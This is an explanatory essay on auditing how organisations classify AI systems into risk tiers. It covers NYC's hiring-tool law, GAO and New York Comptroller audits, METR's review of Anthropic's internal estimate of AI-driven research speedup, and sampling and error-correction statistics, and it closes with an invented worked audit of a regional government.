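According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives a software score exactly as much weight as an interview could conclude that it has no duties. An auditor would need to find out how recruiters actually use the score to test that conclusion.

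*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that employers published only 19 bias audits in the first six months of New York City's law. This count doesn't show what share of employers complied, because nobody has a list of employers that use covered tools, and some employers that published nothing were right not to.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called New York City's enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems, so even if only half of those are real, the city missed most of them.

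Both teams looked at the same companies, so the sample doesn't explain the gap. The Comptroller blamed the poor reviews on city staff not following their own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office.

The 17 potential problems concern employers that had accepted that the law applied to them and posted an audit, so they can't be counted as 17 wrong tiers. Neither team could tell from these documents whether employers that posted nothing had classified their tools correctly.

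The city mostly relied on complaints to find those employers. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the right department. Test calls are a cheap way to audit a complaints system, and other authorities could easily copy them.

Even if the hotline were fixed, complaints would be an unreliable way to find wrong classifications. Candidates can't complain about software if they don't know it assessed them, and an employer that wrongly thinks the law doesn't cover its tool won't send the required notice. The people affected by a wrong classification are therefore among the least likely to report it. The city has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including using interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These methods should help more than another review of posted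 documents.

The city has a similar weakness when it oversees its own software. A follow-up report by the Comptroller found that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State (2026)).

### Checking what agencies declare

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared 20 agencies' AI inventories, which listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, against the government's instructions. Only five agencies gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

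The 75% is the share of agencies with at least one bad entry, not the share of entries that were wrong, so agencies with long lists had more chances to be counted among the 15. These inventories also predate the federal risk tiers, and many of the faults were problems such as a missing project stage. Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the instructions, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are 'not fully comprehensive and accurate,' GAO reports*. Nine had included research uses they were supposed to leave out.

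GAO's other approach was to examine a single tool closely. Homeland Security's inventory listed two cybersecurity uses, including Automated Scoring and Feedback. GAO concluded that this tool did not have the characteristics of AI, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'*. The department acknowledged that its review process did not confirm whether entries were AI. An auditor who only checked for blank fields could have passed the entry.

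Listing ordinary software as AI does little harm by itself. Leaving an AI system out of the inventory matters more, and a better review of the department's entries would not catch it. The department agreed to verify its submissions more thoroughly, but GAO still found gaps in the next inventory.

The New York State Comptroller found a case of the more serious mistake in an audit of four state agencies, reported by Government Technology. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition system from its own AI review, even though the state's guidelines count such systems as AI. An auditor who sampled only systems that had gone through the AI review would have missed it. Staff at the Office for the Aging were not sure whether the state's AI policy covered a companion device for older people. The details about both agencies come from *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*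 by BABL AI, an audit firm with an interest in the demand for audits.

### An evaluator with access to internal data

One recent case shows how much an auditor can learn from evidence that the public never sees. Under its own safety policy, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has to decide whether AI is dramatically speeding up its research. The policy sets a threshold that works similarly to a legal risk tier. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

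In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just under two but called it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded two.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

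The public statement was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But it understated how close the company was to the threshold and how uncertain the estimate was, and nobody could have discovered that from the public report. One estimate just below a threshold doesn't establish a pattern like that of the Gujarat auditors, whose dishonesty showed in hundreds of readings, so often just below the limit, and in the back-checks. Anthropic also gave METR the document that revealed its doubts.

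METR's measurements do not show whether Anthropic had met the threshold either. Most of METR's team judged that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

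*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a lighter review of another part of the August report, based only on the company's internal version. Reviewers who work this way can find weak arguments and unsupported claims, but they are much less likely to find a relevant fact that the company left out, because they have nothing to compare the report with.

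### Cost

Deep audits take a lot of staff time. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or around 27 person-weeks, and included about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). An organisation with 200 AI systems would need roughly 100 person-years to examine them all this way.

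Most tiers do not take that much work to check. METR was trying to measure how fast a company's research was speeding up, which Anthropic's own staff could not agree on. Finding out whether a CV tool ranks people is much easier. The Gujarat researchers also got good results by repeating only a fifth of the readings, because auditors could not predict which ones would be checked. The next section covers how many files an organisation would need to sample.

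A very cheap audit can also be a waste of money. Factories under Gujarat's old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than the usual cost of taking and analysing samples properly. Auditors under the new system received 45,000. If an authority pays a reviewer for one hour to classify a complicated product, it should expect the reviewer to copy the provider's answer.

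### Confidentiality

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks is ideal.

An audit can still be useful if the auditor sees everything relevant and the public sees only the conclusion. It helps if the auditor also discloses what was left out of the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions they are taking on trust.

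A right to stop publication is more worrying than a right to remove details. Anthropic could have stopped publication of Jurkovic and colleagues' review, though the review was published without redactions and with its conclusions unchanged. If companies could veto many audits, the published ones might be mostly favourable, and outsiders could not tell.

The objection is also weaker for most risk tiers. An auditor usually needs to know what a product does and how people use it, not how the company trained the model. A recruitment firm can let an auditor try its ranking tool without revealing its code. The most sensitive evidence will often be personal data, such as applicants' CVs, and invented CVs can replace some of it.

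### Auditors who disagree

If experts disagree about the right tier, a company may reasonably ask why an auditor's opinion should count for more than its own. Under New York City's Local Law 144, for example, much can depend on the auditor. The rules specify which figures to report, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

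*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) offers a partial solution by having auditors first turn the law into a list of explicit criteria. If two auditors then disagree, they can identify which criterion they disagree about. But they may also disagree about what belongs on the list. The framework requires the company to have assessed the tool's risks before the bias audit, while the law requires at minimum an analysis of how often different groups are selected. Another auditor could derive a shorter list from the same law and pass a company that would fail under this framework.

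It also helps to separate questions of fact from questions of law. Two auditors who try the same tool should agree on whether it ranks people. If they agree on that but still choose different tiers, the rule may be unclear, and they should record the case as disputed rather than as the provider's error. That record would be more useful than a verdict to whoever has to improve the guidelines.

The organisation should also have a chance to correct the auditor. After reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the company's changes, with an appendix on the differences between them. Publishing both lets readers see what changed METR's mind.

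### Pressure to overclassify

Audits might push companies into the higher tier whether or not their systems belong there. If auditors examine only systems in the lower tier, a nervous provider can avoid all criticism by calling everything high-risk. The Danish letters are only partly reassuring. People who reported more income after a warning were probably being more honest, since few would pay tax on money they never earned, but a large company facing a €15 million fine might well classify a system too high and accept the unnecessary paperwork.

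The Gujarat experiment gives a better reason to think that auditing need not cause this. Under the new system, auditors still reported passes about five percentage points more often than the back-checks did. They had become much more accurate without, on average, reporting too many failures. The experiment also paid them for matching the back-checks, not for catching polluters. An AI auditor who earned a bonus for every system they reported as underclassified would have an incentive to report correctly classified systems too.

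An authority can reduce the pressure to classify systems too high by sampling both tiers and reporting overclassification as an error too. It could also let a provider correct an honest mistake without a fine, as long as the provider had recorded its reasons for choosing the tier. When an auditor agrees that a system belongs in the lower tier, the provider should get that in writing. A small firm could show it to customers who would otherwise insist on the high-risk paperwork to be safe.

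## A worked audit of one organisation's classifications

The organisation, its systems and the audit results in this example are invented. The organisation is a regional government that runs vocational colleges, employs several thousand people and uses AI in most of its offices. It declares 400 AI systems, of which it rates 340 low and 60 high. "High" means high-risk under the AI Act, and "low" means any lower tier, including systems for which the region claims the Article 6(3) exemption. The region built some of the systems, which makes it their provider, and bought the rest. For a bought system, the auditors check whether the tier in the region's records fits how its staff use the system.

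The auditors judge every system as it was on 1 November 2026, under the law as amended in July, so that all reviewers look at the same version.

### Searching for undeclared systems

GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) tells auditors to check that a list is complete before they draw a sample from it. An older guide, GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, explains why with an example about weighing employees. If auditors pick people from a year-old staff list, they may get a very precise average weight, but it will be the average for last year's staff, however large the sample.

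The region's auditors first search purchasing records for AI products and for AI features that suppliers have added to existing contracts. They find 12 undeclared systems. They then search sign-in logs and find ten, eight of which were also in the purchasing records, for a total of 14 different systems.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many systems both searches missed. The logs contain eight of the 12 systems from the purchasing records, or two-thirds. If the logs contain two-thirds of all undeclared systems, the ten found there imply a total of 15, one more than the two searches found.

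Interviewers then find two more systems, both free apps that staff use on their own phones. The estimate was too low because it assumes that a system missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other, but free apps on private phones are missing from both. The interviewers find these apps by asking people how they do a particular task rather than whether they use AI, since some staff don't think of the apps as AI.

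Four of the 16 undeclared systems are high-risk. The auditors report them separately from the misclassified systems because nobody had assigned them a tier.

### Dividing the list into groups

A random sample of all 340 low-rated systems would contain many spelling checkers and few exemption claims. GAO's older guide suggests separating records that are likely to contain errors from those that are not, which is called stratified sampling. The auditors make three groups of low-rated systems:

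- 40 for which the region claims an exemption, all of which they review
- 100 others in sensitive functions such as personnel, education and benefits, of which they review 50
- 200 in all other functions, of which they review 30

They also review 30 of the 60 high-rated systems. If they reviewed only low-rated systems, they would find only underclassifications and could not tell whether the region underclassifies systems more often than it overclassifies them.

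Within each group that they sample, the auditors choose systems at random, so that they can apply the result to the whole group.

| Group | Systems | Reviewed | Wrong tiers found | Estimated wrong tiers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, exemption claimed | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Low, sensitive functions | 100 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Low, other functions | 200 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
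| High | 60 | 30 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

The auditors reviewed half of the sensitive group, so they doubled the five errors they found there to estimate 10. Adding the estimates of 10 and 0 for the other two low-rated groups gives 20 wrong tiers among the 340 low-rated systems, or 5.9%. Dividing the 15 errors found by the 120 low-rated systems reviewed would give 12.5%, which is too high because the auditors deliberately reviewed a larger share of the systems likely to be misclassified.

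The sample of high-rated systems suggests that eight are overclassified. The region therefore has about 72 high-risk systems on its list: the 52 it rated correctly and the 20 it rated too low. It missed 20 of the 72, or 28%. Including the four undeclared high-risk systems, it missed 24 of 76, or 32%. It overclassified only eight of about 328 lower-tier systems, or 2.4%. A manager who saw only the 5.9% figure, though it is correct, would not realise that the region had missed more than a quarter of its high-risk systems.

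### What zero errors in 30 means

The auditors found no errors among the 30 systems from other functions, but this doesn't mean there are none among the other 170. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave surgeons a simple rule for this situation. If a complication has not happened in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule is meant for samples larger than 30, so this sample is just too small for it, but the result is close. It gives 10%, and the exact calculation gives 9.5%:

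1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The last column of the table gives the largest number of wrong tiers each group could have and still produce as few errors as the auditors found in at least 5% of random samples. For the region's 200 systems, where a sample of 30 contained no errors, that limit is 17. In a very large group, the limit would be 9.5%, equivalent to 19 systems in 200. The region's limit is slightly lower because the auditors checked 15% of its systems.

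Adding the limits for the three low-rated groups would give 44 wrong tiers, or 13%, but that total is too pessimistic. If the two sampled groups each had 17 wrong tiers, the chance of results this good in both would be about 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the same criticism of adding up limits from the rule of three. The auditors should therefore report a separate limit for each group.

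The estimate for the last group is also fragile. Each of the 30 systems sampled from that group represents 6.7 systems, so one error among them would have raised the overall estimate from 5.9% to 7.8%.

The auditors should therefore decide in advance what to do with a system they can't examine. GAO tells auditors to treat an item as an error if they cannot test it in any way, for example because the documents are missing. If the item does not apply, they replace it with another. In this audit, a system that the region retired in October would be replaced, but one whose supplier refuses access would count as an error. If the auditors replaced systems they couldn't examine, an organisation could improve its result by losing files. But a missing file does not prove that the tier is wrong, so the auditors should also give the result without such cases.

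### How many systems to sample

If 5% of tiers are wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen system is correct is 0.95, and the chance that 59 in a row are correct is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. An auditor who reviews 59 systems and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. In general, for a confidence level C and an error rate E that the auditor wants to rule out,

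n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − E)

The quality-control magazine Quality Digest gives the same formula and figure, 59. GAO uses 58, which gives 94.9% confidence. To support "below 1%", the auditor needs 299 systems without an error, and Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives the same number.

| To support an error rate below | Very large group | Group of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 27 |
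| 5% | 59 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 155 |

A US rule on fuel audits, reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, also sets a sample size of 29 items where the tolerable error rate is 10%. The region's sample of 30 is about that size, but it supports an error rate "below 5%" with only 79% confidence.

The last column is lower because it adjusts for the fact that each system the auditors check leaves fewer unchecked. A function for the statistics software R, described by RDocumentation, calculates sample sizes with and without this adjustment. Even with it, the auditors would have to review more than three-quarters of 200 systems to rule out a 1% error rate, so they might as well review them all.

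These sample sizes are sufficient only if the auditors find no errors. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, GAO's table requires 45 items if there are no errors, 78 if there is one and 105 if there are two. Auditors who expect a few errors should therefore start with a larger sample. If they find an error in the first 45 systems, they should not keep adding systems until the rate looks acceptable, because each addition gives an unacceptable error rate another chance to pass. GAO advises auditors to consult a sampling specialist before extending a sample that has failed.

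### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

The audit covers 150 declared systems. The auditors remove the tier and any exemption claim from each file, mix the files from all four groups and give them to two reviewers, who don't see each other's answers. Reviewers who knew that a file came from the exemption group might look harder for an error there than in a file marked high-risk.

The reviewers choose different tiers for 33 of the 150 systems, which is unsurprising given how often experts disagreed in earlier studies. A third person, the adjudicator, reads both sets of reasons, tries the software if necessary and chooses a tier, still without knowing the region's answer. The adjudicator also checks 20 randomly chosen files on which the reviewers agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

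The audit report should keep the reviewers' original answers. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, the experts worked alone and did not reconcile their scores afterwards, because the researchers considered the level of agreement a result in itself. An audit eventually needs one answer for each system, but 33 disagreements are also useful. If 20 of them concern the word "preparatory", for example, the region probably needs clearer instructions more than more careful staff.

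### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The estimate of 20 wrong tiers assumes that the final answers are all correct. If the process never marks a correct tier as wrong but finds only 80% of the wrong ones, the true number is about 20 / 0.8 = 25, or 7.4%.

A cheaper audit with a single reviewer would need a larger correction. Suppose the reviewer flags 20% of a random sample as wrong. Two figures describe the reviewer's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of wrong tiers that the reviewer flags, here 0.8. Specificity is the share of correct tiers that the reviewer leaves alone, here 0.9. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use a formula called the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

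true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For this reviewer, it gives (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or 14.3%.

Suppose 100 of 700 systems have the wrong tier. The reviewer flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 60 of the 600 correct ones, for a total of 140 flags, or 20% of all the systems. Only 80 of the 140 flags, or 57%, are right. An organisation that changed every flagged tier would therefore correct 80 errors but introduce 60 new ones.

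The next table shows how the answer changes if the reviewers are less accurate but still flag 20%. The last column uses a formula from *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated share of wrong tiers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 17.6% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14.3% | 57% |
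| 0.6 | 0.9 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 7.7% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | −9% | Impossible |

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9 gets the right total only because the missed errors and false flags happen to cancel out. Two-fifths of that reviewer's flags are wrong. Specificity matters more than sensitivity in this table because most tiers are correct, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false flags. A reviewer with a specificity of 0.8 would flag 20% of systems even if every tier were correct.

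The negative result in the last row means the figures are inconsistent with each other. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* sets such results to zero. That is a reasonable way to avoid reporting a negative rate, but in an audit it could hide a problem. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result can arise because the assumed accuracy is wrong or comes from a group too different from the one under study. In a small sample, it can also occur by chance.

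The hardest part is measuring the reviewers' accuracy. The auditors could have a panel with full access to the software settle some real cases, then check how often each reviewer gets them right. This would be better than testing reviewers on the practical examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines, which come with the Commission's answers, because the reviewers may have read those examples and most real files are less clear. Exemption claims are probably harder to judge than spelling checkers, so the auditors should measure accuracy and apply the correction separately for each group.

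The auditors would need many test cases to correct for a reviewer's errors. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant people tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, partly because the estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV. Similarly, if a reviewer flagged 20 of 100 systems, and the region's auditors had measured the reviewer's accuracy on 50 wrong tiers and 50 correct ones, the true share of wrong tiers could be anywhere from about zero to 30%. The auditors would often do better to spend the money on a second reviewer and an adjudicator than on a more precise correction.

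### A file that was wrong from the start

The region's own developers built a tool that sorts applications to its vocational colleges. The file lists the tool under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, on the grounds that it only groups applications by course. One reviewer accepts this, but the other notices an unexplained column called "completion" in a user manual screenshot.

The adjudicator collects the following evidence:

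- The specification, written before the launch, asks for a prediction of how likely each applicant is to finish the course.
- The version history shows that the first release already contained the prediction.
- The adjudicator submits 20 invented applications that differ only in school attendance, and the tool lists those with better attendance first.
- Two admissions officers say that they read from the top and stop when the course is full.

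The first three items are enough to determine the tier. Annex III lists decisions on admission to education, and predicting from personal data whether someone will finish a course is profiling, which rules out the exemption. The officers' habits make the error more harmful, but the tool would be high-risk even if they read every application.

The specification and version history also establish when the error began. A test of the current software would have shown that the tier is wrong today, but not when the error began, because the developers might have added the prediction last month.

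The evidence does not show why the file left out the prediction. The writer may have copied an early project summary, or may have wanted to avoid the high-risk requirements. GAO requires auditors to look into the cause of each error. In this case the cause could also affect a future penalty, because Article 80 provides for fines if a provider misclassifies a system to circumvent the rules.

### A file that later use made wrong

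The personnel department bought a tool that estimates how long it will take to answer each question from staff about pay or leave. The department used the estimates to plan how many people it needed on its enquiry desk. Annex III doesn't list that use, and the region rated the tool low risk. A year later, the head of the desk began comparing each employee's actual times with the estimates and using the results in appraisals.

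Both reviewers would have passed the original file. They find the change because the auditors also gave them evidence of current use:

- The contract and the original classification note describe only planning.
- The supplier's instructions tell customers not to use the estimates to assess individual workers.
- The tool's log shows a new monthly report, sorted by employee, that somebody first created in March 2026.
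- Six appraisal forms from May quote the figures in that report.
- The head of the desk confirms that the figures affected two of the ratings.

Annex III covers evaluating workers' performance, so this use is high-risk. The appraisal forms show that the report was used for this purpose. The log alone would not have shown this, because the head of the desk might have used the report only to find out which questions took longest.

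The contract and the note show that the person who classified the tool did nothing wrong. The region's mistake was not reviewing the tier when the tool's use changed. Giving that person more training would not prevent the next misclassification, but requiring managers to report new uses might.

### What to do after a finding

The region should first correct its records by reclassifying the admissions tool as high-risk from its first day of use, and the enquiry tool from the date of the first appraisal that relied on it. Each entry should include the evidence, the version of the law and the name of the person who approved the change. For the four overclassified systems in the sample, the region should record the lower tier and drop the paperwork it no longer needs.

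It then decides whether people can keep using the system. For the enquiry tool, the simplest solution is to stop using its estimates in appraisals, delete the monthly report and go back to using the estimates for planning, so that the tool can return to the lower tier. The colleges could keep sorting applications by course if the developers removed the prediction, but the region would have to reassess the changed tool before claiming an exemption.

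The AI Act does not yet require the region to do this, and the July amendment may give it until August 2030. But data protection and discrimination law already apply, and waiting until 2030 would be hard to justify to applicants whom nobody considered because the tool put them at the bottom of the list.

The region should tell the colleges why it is changing the admissions tool, and tell its data protection officer that both systems may need a new or revised DPIA. The colleges should reconsider applicants whose files nobody read, and the personnel department should redo the two appraisal ratings. It is less clear whether the region should tell the market surveillance authority, because Article 80 describes what happens when an authority suspects a wrong exemption, not when a provider finds one itself. The region should take legal advice on this. A dated record that it corrected the tier voluntarily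 would at least help it answer a later accusation that it was avoiding the rules.

Next, the region looks for sister systems, which are others that may have the same error. The developers say they reused the prediction in a tool that matches apprentices with employers. The region had rated that tool low, and it is one of the 50 systems in sensitive functions that the auditors did not sample. The region corrects the tool's tier too, but the auditors do not add it to the five errors in their sample, because it came from a targeted search and their estimate of ten errors already allows for about five among the unsampled systems.

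On that estimate, about one in ten of the remaining 49 systems in sensitive functions probably has the wrong tier, so the region should review them all. For the 170 unreviewed systems in other functions, it could start with 21 more chosen at random. If those are also correct, the region will have checked 51 systems in these functions without finding an error, and can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the systems in them have the wrong tier.

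Finally, the region gives each system a date for its next review and names the person responsible. The enquiry tool should get an early date, because the region can check its log within a few months to see whether anyone has started sorting the figures by employee again.
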